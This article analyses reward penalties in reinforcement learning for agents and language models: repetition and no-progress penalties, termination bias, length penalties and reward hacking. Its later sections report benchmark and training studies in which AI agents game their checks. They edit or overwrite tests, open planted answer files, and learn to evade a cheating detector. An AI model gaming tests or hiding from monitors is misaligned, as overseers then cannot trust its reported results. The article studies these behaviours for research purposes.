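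The penalized agent searched more widely before it began to succeed more often, which also fits the argument. By training step 50, it was repeating 51.5% of its observations, against 66.1% for the other agent, and saw about 22 different observations per episode instead of 15. Both agents' episodes averaged 44.8 steps at that point, so the penalized agent repeated itself less because it looked in more places, not because its episodes were shorter. Their success rates in training were still almost the same, at 20.7% and 21.3%. The penalized agent pulled ahead only in the second half of training, reaching 49.3% against 41.9%.

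The agents' behavior in failed episodes is the most direct evidence on persistence. These episodes ran for all 50 steps, and in the controlled pair, 72% of the unpenalized agent's steps were repeats, compared with 56–57% of the penalized agent's. The gap was wider with full training, where the researchers compared their penalized agent with one they had retrained without the penalty using GiGPO, a group-relative method. In failed episodes on seen scenes, 72% of the GiGPO agent's steps were repeats, compared with 27% of the penalized agent's, and the penalized agent was still reaching new states when it ran out of steps. However, it failed only six of the 128 episodes on seen scenes and seven on unseen ones, so the 27% figure is based on very few runs.

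### The agents had no way to leave

In ALFWorld, the agent can move, look around, and take, put down, open, close, examine, clean, heat, cool or use objects. It has no action for stopping or reporting failure. An episode ends when the agent completes the task or reaches 50 steps.

An agent in this position can't end the episode early, and it is penalized for doing nothing. An invalid action always produces "Nothing happens.", which brings a penalty of a fortieth every time after the first. Looking around an unchanged room repeats an earlier text and brings the same penalty. Li and Shi's warning that an agent can avoid a stalling penalty by doing nothing therefore doesn't apply here. False claims of success don't help either, because the environment checks the objects, not what the agent says. The best remaining way to reduce the penalty was to search better. The experiment shows that a penalty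 can improve what an agent does with a fixed number of tries, but it can't show whether the agent would have chosen to use them all.

The paper's proof about coverage also holds only for episodes of a given length. If an episode contains L observations and D of them are repeats, the agent has seen L − D different ones and its penalty is D/40, so a lower penalty means the agent has seen more only when L is fixed. An agent that makes 50 observations, 40 of them different, gets a penalty of 0.25, while one that leaves after its first observation gets no penalty but has seen almost nothing. On the penalty alone, leaving is better, and a search with ten repeats is worth starting only if its chance of success is above 25%.

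Early in training the odds were far worse than that. Around step 25, the penalized agent repeated itself about 30 times per episode, which incurred a total penalty of roughly 0.75, and it succeeded 11% of the time. Its average return was about −0.6. The return rose to around −0.4 by step 50 and to a little above zero by step 100. If ALFWorld had let the agent quit for a return of 0, quitting immediately would have earned more than searching for at least the first half of this training run. The agent might never have developed the habits that later made it successful.

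Koenig and Simmons's guarantee depends on the same condition, since in their problem only reaching the goal ends the search. If every room in the four-room example had an off switch, pressing it would take one step and end the penalties, for a value of −1. Any route to the goal longer than one step would have a lower value, so after trying a few actions in rooms A and B, the robot would learn to switch itself off in room A.

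WebShop does let an agent end the episode by buying any product, so an agent could avoid further penalties by buying something unsuitable. There is no sign that the penalized agent did this. Its average episode was only slightly shorter than the GiGPO agent's (5.2 steps against 5.5), and its score was higher than the published ones. But the share of repetitive steps fell only from 43% to 41%, compared with a fall from 45% to 12% in ALFWorld. Dupty and colleagues didn't train a WebShop agent with the penalty switched off, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed there.

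### How far the result reaches

The controlled comparison consists of one training run with the penalty and one without. A lead of 24 tasks out of 128, with a similar lead on unseen scenes, is unlikely to be due to luck in the test episodes. It could still be due to luck in training, because two runs of the same method can turn out quite differently and the experiment has no repeat runs to measure this variation.

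The size of the penalty mattered a lot. At 1/100 of the success reward, the agent did no better than with no penalty, and at 1/10 training became unstable. At 1/10, the penalties for 30 repeats in an early episode would add up to three times the success reward. The useful range may be narrow, and it probably shifts with the length of the task and the number of repeats an untrained agent makes.

Some of the benefits also shrank with longer training. Both fully trained agents chose valid actions about 97–98% of the time on seen scenes, with the GiGPO agent slightly ahead. On unseen scenes, the GiGPO agent followed an invalid action with a valid one 78.1% of the time, against 64.6% for the penalized agent, the reverse of the controlled result. The penalized agent still searched more widely, visiting 5.2 locations per episode on seen scenes, against 3.7 for the GiGPO agent, and it used fewer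 steps.

The model was small, and Dupty and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may get stuck less often, so the penalty would have fewer stalls to correct. Both environments are text-based and allow a limited set of actions. In a noisier environment, the detector would miss some repeats because it matches them word for word. ALFWorld has no forbidden actions, so the test can't be used to tell whether an agent pushed to keep trying would start breaking rules.

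Designers of search agents have applied the same idea to tasks where stopping is easy. These agents answer questions by looking up documents, and they can end the search at any time by giving an answer. *StepSearch* (2025) scores each search by the new information it brings in, measured against the documents known to contain the answer, minus a penalty for redundancy. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes penalties for repetitive searches and for answering before the agent has recorded a single fact. An agent that answers that early also gets a final reward of 0, even if the answer is right, so it can't get around the repetition penalty by guessing at the start.

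## The case that penalties teach agents to stop trying

The ALFWorld agents could not end their own episodes, so a penalty for repeating themselves could only change how they searched. If an agent is able to quit, it can avoid further penalties by doing so, and training reinforces quitting if it yields a higher return than searching.

### Why ending an episode looks attractive

Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 0.01 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99. Walking the corridors forever is then worth −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1. Switching itself off is worth 0, because no penalties are added after the episode ends. The difference of 1 equals the reward for the key.

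The 0 is usually a default that nobody chose. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) traced its effects in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates whether each action came from the expert or the agent, and the agent gets more reward for actions that look like the expert's. In one common version, these rewards can be positive or negative. An untrained agent's actions are easy to tell from the expert's, so its early rewards tend to be negative. Such agents commonly learn to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

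To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues treat the end of an episode as a state where the agent stays forever and receives a reward r at every step. Most algorithms set r to 0, but theirs has the discriminator learn r by comparing how the expert's and the agent's episodes end. Ending an episode is then worth r/(1 − γ). If r were −0.01 for the robot, switching off would be worth −1, the same as walking forever, so the robot would no longer have a reason to switch off.

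In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) use the term "termination bias" for the tendency to end episodes early. They trained agents in small grid worlds with the same penalty at every step and no reward for success. In an empty room where only reaching the goal ended the episode, the agents succeeded every time. In another room, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. There the agents went to the nearest door. One part of the paper gives their success rate as 25% and another gives it as 38%. Opening doors at random would give 25%.

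The learned value for endings didn't solve the four-door problem. In Jena and colleagues' own implementation of the method, agents opened the red door 26% of the time. The method gives every ending the same long-run value, so it can remove the advantage of leaving without favouring the correct door. Agents succeeded 93% of the time when the penalty at each step depended on how much the action differed from the expert's, and 97% when expert-like actions could also earn positive rewards. This suggests that the robot needs separate values for finding the key, reporting failure and switching off.

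### When quitting is the best policy

A textbook example shows how large the penalty for each step must be before an ideal agent prefers to lose. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, describes a grid four squares wide and three high, with one exit worth +1 and the other −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. The standard penalty is 0.04 per step, and the chapter also describes the best policy for several other penalties.

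| Cost per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| 1.6284 or more | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the losing one |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Take the shortest route to the winning exit and risk slipping into the losing one |
| Below 0.0221 | Take no risks, even if that means walking into a wall repeatedly |
| A reward instead of a cost | Avoid both exits forever |

The highest threshold is easy to approximate. From the starting corner, the losing exit is four moves away and the winning exit is five. The winning exit is worth 2 more, so if every move succeeded, the agent would choose the losing exit once the penalty per move exceeded 2. Because a move succeeds only 80% of the time, the extra move takes about 1.25 attempts, which lowers the threshold to roughly 2/1.25 = 1.6.

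That is about 40 times the standard step cost. Ordinary step costs are safe in this grid because the winning exit is only one move farther away. Suppose instead that the robot starts beside an off switch worth 0 and knows that the key, worth 1, is 200 steps away. Without discounting, switching off is the better choice once the step cost exceeds 1/200, or 0.005. A no-progress penalty would give the robot a reason to quit only if it expected to waste steps. A robot that knew the way wouldn't expect to waste any, since every step would bring it closer to the key.

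Agents can also learn to quit when continuing would earn more. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, tested this with a tool for teaching Q-learning to students. The agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid. A goal worth 10 lies eight steps away in the opposite corner, and falling into a pit four steps away ends the episode. Every other step costs 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. The pit normally brings a penalty of 10, but Jueng changed it to a reward of 5. The two routes are then worth

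pit: 0.95³ × 5 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 4.0

goal: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.38

The pit would have to be worth 7.774 to match the goal, yet the agent learned to go to the pit in all ten training runs. It kept ending its episodes there before finding the goal, so it never learned what the goal was worth.

Jueng then raised the pit's reward to 20. The agent again went to the pit in all ten runs, but this time that was the best policy, worth 16.86. The two agents' behaviour looked the same, and only calculating the best policy shows the difference. Jueng admits to first mistaking the +5 case for reward hacking. More exploration could help the +5 agent, whereas the second agent would still choose the pit even if it knew everything about the grid.

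Penalties can create the same choice as Jueng's pit, although the pit offered a reward of +5 rather than an escape from penalties. If the penalized ALFWorld agent could have quit for a reward of 0, quitting early in training would have been like choosing the pit, because the agent's average return rose above zero only later.

### The inaction trap

Li and Shi call an agent's retreat into doing nothing the "inaction trap". Their first rule for avoiding it is to penalize specific actions that software can verify and never a lack of progress. Their second is never to train on a penalty alone. They tested the second rule in a controlled experiment but only argued for the first.

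In the experiment, a language model with 30 billion parameters tried to prove mathematical theorems. The proof checker Lean accepted or rejected each step. Li and Shi compared five reward schemes, with three training runs for each. One scheme consisted entirely of a penalty for steps that produced an error, with no reward for a finished proof. In all three runs, the success rate fell to essentially zero. A model that attempts nothing makes no errors, so inaction was a successful way to avoid the penalty. (Learned helplessness in animals is different, because it follows punishment that the animal could not avoid.)

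The three schemes without a penalty survived in every run. One of them gave credit for any valid step, even if it brought the model no closer to a proof. The remaining scheme combined the penalty with credit for desirable steps. Two of its runs collapsed and the third reached a perfect score. Because the results varied so much, Li and Shi draw conclusions only about which schemes survived, not about the size of the differences.

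Li and Shi saw inaction again in simulated airline customer service when they penalized violations of generic rules, such as a rule to confirm before making a risky call. Within a few training iterations, the agent had stopped making the calls entirely. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, didn't cause this collapse, but they also didn't improve on rewarding the outcome alone. Li and Shi don't state whether the run with generic rules kept the outcome reward. If it did, the result would show that a penalty can cause inaction even alongside a reward for success.

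A step cost also hurt training on their four-stage file-handling tasks. They suggest that such a cost is useful only for very long tasks, but don't report whether it made the agent give up early.

Their software-repair experiment suggests the opposite. An agent with 8 billion parameters lost reward for rerunning a failed command or editing code without testing it, and gained credit for running tests and making verifiable edits. In two training runs, its productive actions per episode rose to 6.5 and 11.4, while an agent trained only on outcomes stayed at about 1.5. The penalized mistakes became rare, but both agents fixed almost no bugs. The agent learned to avoid repeated failures without becoming passive, though the credits may be what kept it active, since they directly rewarded much of the extra activity.

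### Does the rule against penalizing stalled progress hold?

The collapse in theorem proving doesn't establish the first rule, because proofs earned no reward. Any chance of an error therefore made an attempt worth less than doing nothing. If success earns a reward of 1, an attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success exceeds its expected penalty, as in the decision model.

Li and Shi's own results show that a penalty alongside an outcome reward need not cause inaction. In one experiment, agents carried out tasks by issuing computer commands and were penalized for destructive ones. Over five training runs, harmful actions fell from 3.71 per episode to 0.66, while productive ones rose from about 4 to about 13. The success rate was around 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. However, this penalty left the agent plenty of harmless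 commands to try, whereas a penalty for stalling can apply to almost anything an unskilled agent does.

An outcome reward also can't counteract the penalty until the agent sometimes succeeds. In group-relative training, the agent learns only from the penalty when every attempt in a group fails, as in the example of four failed searches. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no success. At a success rate of 11%, 39% do not. On a hard task, a penalty added to a reward can therefore act much like a penalty alone for a long stretch of early training, a danger Li and Shi also point out.

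Their distinction between bad actions and missing progress is harder to defend. Rerunning a failed command is both an action that software can verify and a clear case of stalled progress. The penalty that Dupty and colleagues used also fits both descriptions, since software can verify whether a text has appeared before. Li and Shi's warning about inaction also applies to penalties for bad actions, since an agent can avoid issuing a destructive command by doing nothing. It is more useful to ask whether doing nothing avoids the penalty and whether honest attempts are worth more than doing nothing.

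### Why penalizing repeated observations worked

The answers to those questions differ across the experiments.

| Experiment | What brings a penalty | Reward for success | Can the agent avoid the penalty without trying? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors (Jena and colleagues) | Every step | None | Yes, by opening the nearest door | Agents took the nearest door |
| Theorem proving (Li and Shi) | Steps with errors | None | Yes, by attempting nothing | Success fell to zero in all three runs |
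| Computer commands (Li and Shi) | Destructive commands | Yes | Yes | Less harm, more productive actions |
| Household search (Dupty and colleagues) | Repeated observations | Yes | No | Wider search, more success |

In ALFWorld, the household agent incurred penalties even when it did nothing, whereas the theorem-proving model could avoid its penalty by not attempting proofs. That difference alone could explain the household result. The household agent also received a reward for success and occasionally succeeded early in training, so it had successful searches to learn from.

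The size of the penalty can't explain the collapse in theorem proving, because without a reward to offset it, even a tiny penalty makes doing nothing the best policy. Size matters when there is also a reward for success, as in ALFWorld, where a penalty four times as large made training unstable. But a penalty that looks small may be scaled up in training. Li and Shi's method rescales the penalties and the outcome rewards separately before combining them, so that the outcome rewards don't swamp the penalties. Dupty and colleagues instead added their penalty to the task reward and trained with PPO, which compares results with a learned estimate of future reward rather than with a group of other attempts.

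The two penalties also treat first mistakes differently. The theorem-proving penalty applied to every error, so trying even a sensible new idea was risky. The ALFWorld penalty did not apply to the first invalid action in an episode. The fully trained ALFWorld agent still tried actions that might fail in familiar scenes, making 41 invalid actions compared with the GiGPO agent's 37. But it repeated failed actions only 10 times, compared with 19 for the GiGPO agent.

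A penalty for stalling may still be unsafe when the agent also has a task to complete. The question-asking agents in *Dialogue Telemetry* became over-cautious under a stalling penalty when stalling didn't end the episode. A more decisive test would add a give-up command to ALFWorld and train agents with and without the repetition penalty. If the penalized agents gave up more often on tasks they could have learned to finish, the lack of such a command would explain much of the earlier success.

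### Length penalties in reasoning models

Language models that reason in writing already have such an exit. Yang and colleagues note that in classic reinforcement learning, the environment usually determines when an episode ends. A language model ends its own episode by producing an end-of-text marker. Trainers often penalize long answers to save computation, which amounts to a per-step penalty on every token (a word or part of a word), whether or not that token helps.

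In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters received a reward of 1 for each correct answer and lost 0.005 for each token. After 50 training steps, its answers to arithmetic word problems were less than half as long, and less accurate. The last column shows the average return, which is the accuracy minus the average token penalty. It leaves out a separate penalty for drifting from the original model.

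| Problem set | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% → 35.6% | 78.4 → 29.4 | 0.15 → 0.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% → 8.1% | 97.3 → 39.5 | −0.33 → −0.12 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% → 54.3% | 40.1 → 16.6 | 0.44 → 0.46 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% → 83.9% | 41.3 → 17.7 | 0.77 → 0.75 |

On GSM8K, the model lost accuracy but earned a higher return, so it did what the reward encouraged. This resembles Jueng's +20 pit more than the +5 one. On GSM-Hard, an almost empty answer would have earned close to 0, more than the model earned before or after training. MultiArith, the easiest set, was the only one where shortening the answers also lowered the return. The experiment used a single penalty size, and a smaller one might have removed unnecessary words while losing less accuracy.

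*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often makes models worse. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) describes training runs in which the penalty dominated once answers passed a certain length. Accuracy then drifted down, and training gradually collapsed.

But a model can give a shorter answer without quitting. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters could cut its reasoning on GSM8K by 90% and still answer correctly, because the problems were easy for it. This carried over to harder mathematics, where its reasoning also became much shorter. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of controlling length and found that accuracy in mathematics and programming peaked at an intermediate length. With longer reasoning,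 the model's most common answer was right more often, but its individual answers varied more.

A hard length limit can shorten reasoning without penalizing every token. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) describes ThinkPrune, a method that cuts answers off at a maximum length and lowers the maximum in stages. A truncated answer usually gets no reward because it is incomplete. Models trained this way learned to reason more briefly with little loss of performance. Stopping earlier within the limit brings no extra reward, so the model has no incentive to give up on a problem while it still has enough tokens left to solve it.

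Another approach penalizes length only in correct answers, as Chang and colleagues did for redundant checking. According to *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), an earlier method called Short-RL showed that this can make training more stable, but the reason is an open question. Part of the reason may be that it removes the incentive to give up on hard problems. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, each penalized token subtracts 0.002, and a model solves a hard problem 10% of the time with 100 tokens and 2% of the time with 20. If the penalty applies to every answer, the long attempt is worth 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 on average and the short one 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02, so the short attempt is better. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the long attempt is worth 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 and the short one about 0.02, so the long attempt is better.

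A strong reward for brevity can shorten answers too quickly. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Light-R1's training capped the reward for shorter correct answers to keep answer length from collapsing early on. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a penalty that begins only as an answer nears the maximum length. For correct answers, the penalty is weaker on problems the model seldom solves. Any answer cut off at the limit receives the full penalty, so the model can't benefit from rambling up to the limit.

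Stopping early should do the most harm on problems that a model can solve only some of the time. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length mattered mainly on these problems. It also found that rewards based directly on length can backfire, leading models to write longer answers and repeat themselves in cycles instead of stopping early.

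## The case that agents under penalty turn to loopholes

An agent that loses reward for stalled steps can search better, stop, or make up the loss with reward it hasn't earned. The robot might game the progress detector, for example by opening one broom cupboard after another because each counts as new, or it might ignore the detector and hand in a fake key. A well-chosen formula can prevent much of the gaming, but only a good final check can catch the fake key.

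### Gaming the measure of progress

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score points for hitting targets along the course, not for progressing around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

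The same thing happened in the 1990s with a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because each lap earned reward on the stretch towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

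A penalty can have the same kind of loophole as those rewards for progress. In the crowd simulation by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the penalty for not finishing, when based on average speed, could reward a pedestrian for walking away from its goal. For example, a pedestrian might start 10 metres from its goal and drift 2 metres the wrong way in the 20 seconds allowed. With typical values in their energy formula, the penalty becomes a reward of about 270, while standing still for the whole episode uses only about 45 units of energy. Drifting away more slowly would bring an even larger reward. The researchers also analysed an earlier reward for walking at a preferred speed in any direction, which leads pedestrians to take a longer route at full speed when they ought to slow down.

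Language models also game secondary rewards. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Yang and colleagues conclude more generally that each extra piece of reward shaping gives the policy something new to exploit.

### Why potential differences can't be farmed

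Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaped reward that avoids the bicycle's problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the robot is to the key. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem is that adding F to the original rewards doesn't change which policies are optimal.

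Suppose three rooms, A, B and C, form a loop and have potentials of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, with no discounting. The table compares the potential-based reward with a scheme that only rewards progress and one that only penalizes the lack of it.

| Move | Potential difference | Reward for progress only | Penalty for no progress only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| B to C | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
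| C to A | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Whole lap | 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

If the designer rewards only progress, the robot earns as much from five laps as from the key. With potential differences, it loses on the way back to A everything it gained on the way to C. This also holds with discounting. At γ = 0.99, the three extra rewards, discounted to the start of the lap at A, are 0.099, 0.097 and −0.196, which add up to zero.

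The cancellation works for any route. Each step adds the potential of the new state, and the next step subtracts it. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. With discounting, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The second term depends only on where the agent started, so it shifts every policy's value by the same amount. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that near-optimal policies therefore also stay near-optimal, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

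Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward may change the best policy, unless the designer can assume more about the task.

Under the theorem, shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, even when that reward is wrong. If the final check accepts a look-alike key and handing one in is the best policy before shaping, it is still the best policy afterward.

The guarantee also depends on how the program handles the end of an episode. Without discounting, the final state must have a potential of 0. If the robot walks to room C and switches itself off, the formula subtracts the 0.2 the robot collected on the way. A program that skips this subtraction gives the robot 0.2 for walking to C and quitting, which the original task never rewarded. The theorem also concerns only which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it. A badly chosen potential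 can still lead a learner in the wrong direction for a long time.

### Why a no-progress penalty is not of this form

The theorem doesn't cover a no-progress penalty, because the penalty adds up to −0.1 around the loop, while potential differences add up to zero (last column of the table).

With discounting, considering a robot that stands still is enough to prove that the formula can't penalize stalls in every room without also penalizing progress. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the penalty for standing still is 0.01 in every room. Then 0.99Φ − Φ must equal −0.01, so every room must have a potential of 1. Walking to a better room therefore gives 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01, the same penalty as standing still.

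This failure is less dangerous than the bicycle's because extra laps can only reduce the robot's reward. At most, fooling the detector brings its penalties down to zero, which is worth less than finding the key. But a return of zero can be better than what the robot gets from an honest search that usually fails. Early in the ALFWorld experiment by Dupty and colleagues, the penalized agent's average return was about −0.6, so a trick that made every observation look new would have improved it.

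A designer could bring that penalty under the theorem by counting the repeats so far, D, as part of the state and setting the state's potential to −D/40. Each repeat would still be penalized by a fortieth of the success reward. But the final state must have a potential of 0, so the agent would get the whole D/40 back when the episode ended. The penalty would then have no effect under group-relative training that scores each attempt only by its total return. To influence that kind of training, the designer has to leave out the restored reward at the end and give up the theorem's guarantee.

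A penalty for stalling can also serve as a defence against gaming, like the loop penalty in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The trainers subtract 0.3 when the scoring model flags circular reasoning and the final answer isn't exactly right, with a minimum total of 0. An answer that would have scored 0.5 by looping gets 0.2, and one that would have scored 0.3 or less gets 0. The defence works only if the scoring model detects the loops.

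### Faking success on tasks that honest work can't complete

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating in programming by giving models tasks that couldn't be passed honestly, so every pass was a cheat. They took the tasks from two established benchmarks. Each task had a written specification and a set of tests, which they altered to contradict the specification. They either changed one expected answer, say from 2 to 3, or added a second test that required a different answer to the same question. In the main experiments, they told the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were flawed.

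Many models cheated anyway. On 349 tasks from real software projects, altered to include pairs of contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. When the alteration was a single wrong expected answer, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, but only 2.9% of the time on short, self-contained problems altered the same way. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

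Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

A careful reader can spot the contradictions in ImpossibleBench, but Phan and colleagues made success look possible in their agent environments. Each environment sets an assignment that calls for honest work, plants a clue to something like an answer file, and defines an act that counts as cheating, such as opening the file. In several environments, the checker can't accept honest work. The protein design checker accepts only sequences that the researchers planted, and the jigsaw checker rejects the true count of pieces. In the decision model, p is 0 in these environments, but the agent can't know this directly.

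The table gives the percentage of cases in which agents tried to cheat. The overall score averages ten categories, one of which measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's views.

| Agent | Overall | Mathematical proofs | Protein design | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 62 | 20 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39 | 82 | 10 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 92 | 35 | 10 |
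| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70 | 75 | 95 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 95 | 90 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 52 | 95 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 98 | 100 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 98 | 100 | 15 |

These rates cover more than faked success, since an agent that reads the first few lines of an answer file usually counts as having cheated, even if it then discards them or admits what it did. The rates also depend heavily on the software around the model. When the researchers replaced Muse Spark's own agent software with a general-purpose program, its average rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%.

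### Instructions, rejection and difficulty

Small changes in wording had large effects. Zhong and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on the short programming problems. Under the two loosest, which said little more than to implement the specification and leave the tests alone, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. Under the strictest, which told them to stop if a test was flawed, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. On the software projects, GPT-5's rate was 66% with looser instructions and 54% with strict ones. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks. (Letting a model hand the task back also helped, especially with OpenAI's models.)

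CheatBench added either a request for the agent's own work or the words "Don't cheat!" to the prompt. GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 47.4% to 4.2% with the request and 2.8% with the warning. Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 46.0% to 16.3% and 13.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 74.9% to 79.6% with the request and fell to 58.9% with the warning.

An instruction that makes a task sound impossible can make agents more likely to use a loophole. In a chess test that gave agents access to a chess engine, the original prompt said the test measured their ability to beat the best chess algorithms. Phan and colleagues changed only that sentence, to say that the test measured chess ability with other players. GPT-6 Astra then used the engine in 15% of games, down from 90%, and Claude Fable 5.1 used it in none, down from 30%, with 20 games in each condition.

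The evidence on repeated rejection is weaker. When Zhong and colleagues let models submit several times instead of once, with feedback on each failure, average cheating on the contradictory software tasks rose from 33% to 38%. But success on the unaltered tasks also rose, from 80% to 83%. Extra submissions give a model more chances to find a working cheat or a working solution, so the increase in cheating doesn't show that rejection itself makes models cheat.

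CheatBench includes a case in which Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein for a test that its manager would assess. After the checker had rejected seven attempts, the model searched the computer for a colleague's designs, reasoned that it shouldn't look at them, and opened the file in its next command. One case can't separate the effect of the rejections from the effect of having more time to explore, and it doesn't show what was happening inside the model.

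Results from two benchmarks appear to conflict on whether agents hack more when tasks are harder. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted solution files and exploitable bugs in text games such as Wordle. Hacking increased for most models and games as they made the games harder. Zhong and colleagues, however, found more cheating on impossible tasks when the original versions had been easy.

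The decision model is consistent with both results. Making Wordle harder lowers the chance of an honest win but leaves the solution file just as easy to reach. In ImpossibleBench, an honest pass is always impossible, so only the effort of cheating varies, and cheating takes less effort on a simple program than on a complicated one.

### Training that teaches an agent to cheat

The benchmarks measure models that have already been trained, so they can't show which rewards produced the cheating. *Steering RL Training*, a project on interventions against reward hacking, follows a model through reinforcement learning from the start. It rewarded Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, for solving programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the answer, but left out that the model could replace this function by writing its own with the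 same name.

Before training, the model tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of its answers. Under group-relative training with 16 attempts per problem, it learned to exploit it in every run, after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, it cheated in 79% of cases, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests. With the same training but no loophole, cheating stayed at about 0%. The model received no penalty for stalling, so an agent can learn to fake success from the reward for success alone.

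The researchers then penalized answers that a detector identified as cheating, subtracting as much as a correct answer earned. With a perfect detector, cheating stayed at about 0%, and the model became better at programming than one trained without the loophole. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, the model still learned to cheat in one of three runs, and the average cheating rate was 15%. A less accurate detector, based on the model's internal activations, prevented cheating in all its runs, but three runs per condition are too few to rank the detectors. Less accurate detectors generally also penalized innocent answers and left the model worse at programming.

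A penalty can fail because it is too small. If a cheat earns 1, a detector catches a share d of cheats, and each caught cheat loses P, cheating earns 1 − dP on average. When honest attempts nearly always fail and earn 0, training still reinforces cheating unless P exceeds 1/d. At d = 0.9, the penalty has to exceed 1.11. The detectors that Zhong and colleagues tested on their software tasks caught between 42% and 65% of cheats, which would raise that minimum to between 1.5 and 2.4.

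*HACKTRACE* (2026) shows that a model can also learn to hide from the detector. It describes training Qwen3-8B in a setting where the model learns to cheat, with a penalty subtracted from the reward in proportion to a detector's suspicion. One detector used only word frequencies. At first it scored 0.96 at separating cheats from honest passes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. By step 240 its score had fallen to 0.14, which means it usually rated honest passes as more suspicious than cheats. The model had largely stopped writing comments in its code, and 339 of its 344 cheats got past the detector. Cheating was back to 46% of the answers that passed.

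A better detector flagged 96% of those disguised cheats. When the researchers based the penalty on this detector and trained for longer, cheating fell to 0.0% and 21.3% of attempts passed honestly. With a penalty based on the model's own reports of cheating, the cheating rate was 50.9% and the honest pass rate was 12.5%. The better detector lost its advantage when the researchers halved the weight of the penalty.

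In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) update the penalties throughout training. A language model periodically reads the agent's recent answers and writes new penalties for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage. In counselling and creative writing, when the agent was trained on the reward alone, the reward score kept rising but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. The changing penalties allowed training to continue for longer and gave better results on those benchmarks.

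All these penalties target cheating or other bad habits. They show that penalizing the hack itself can reduce hacking, but a no-progress penalty mainly punishes honest attempts that are going badly. The disguised cheats still matter to designers of progress detectors, because a model that can learn to drop its comments to look honest can probably learn to reword a failed action to look new.

### No direct test of a no-progress penalty

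No known experiment has varied a no-progress penalty in training and measured how often the agent hacked its reward. The case that such penalties push agents towards loopholes therefore rests on inference.

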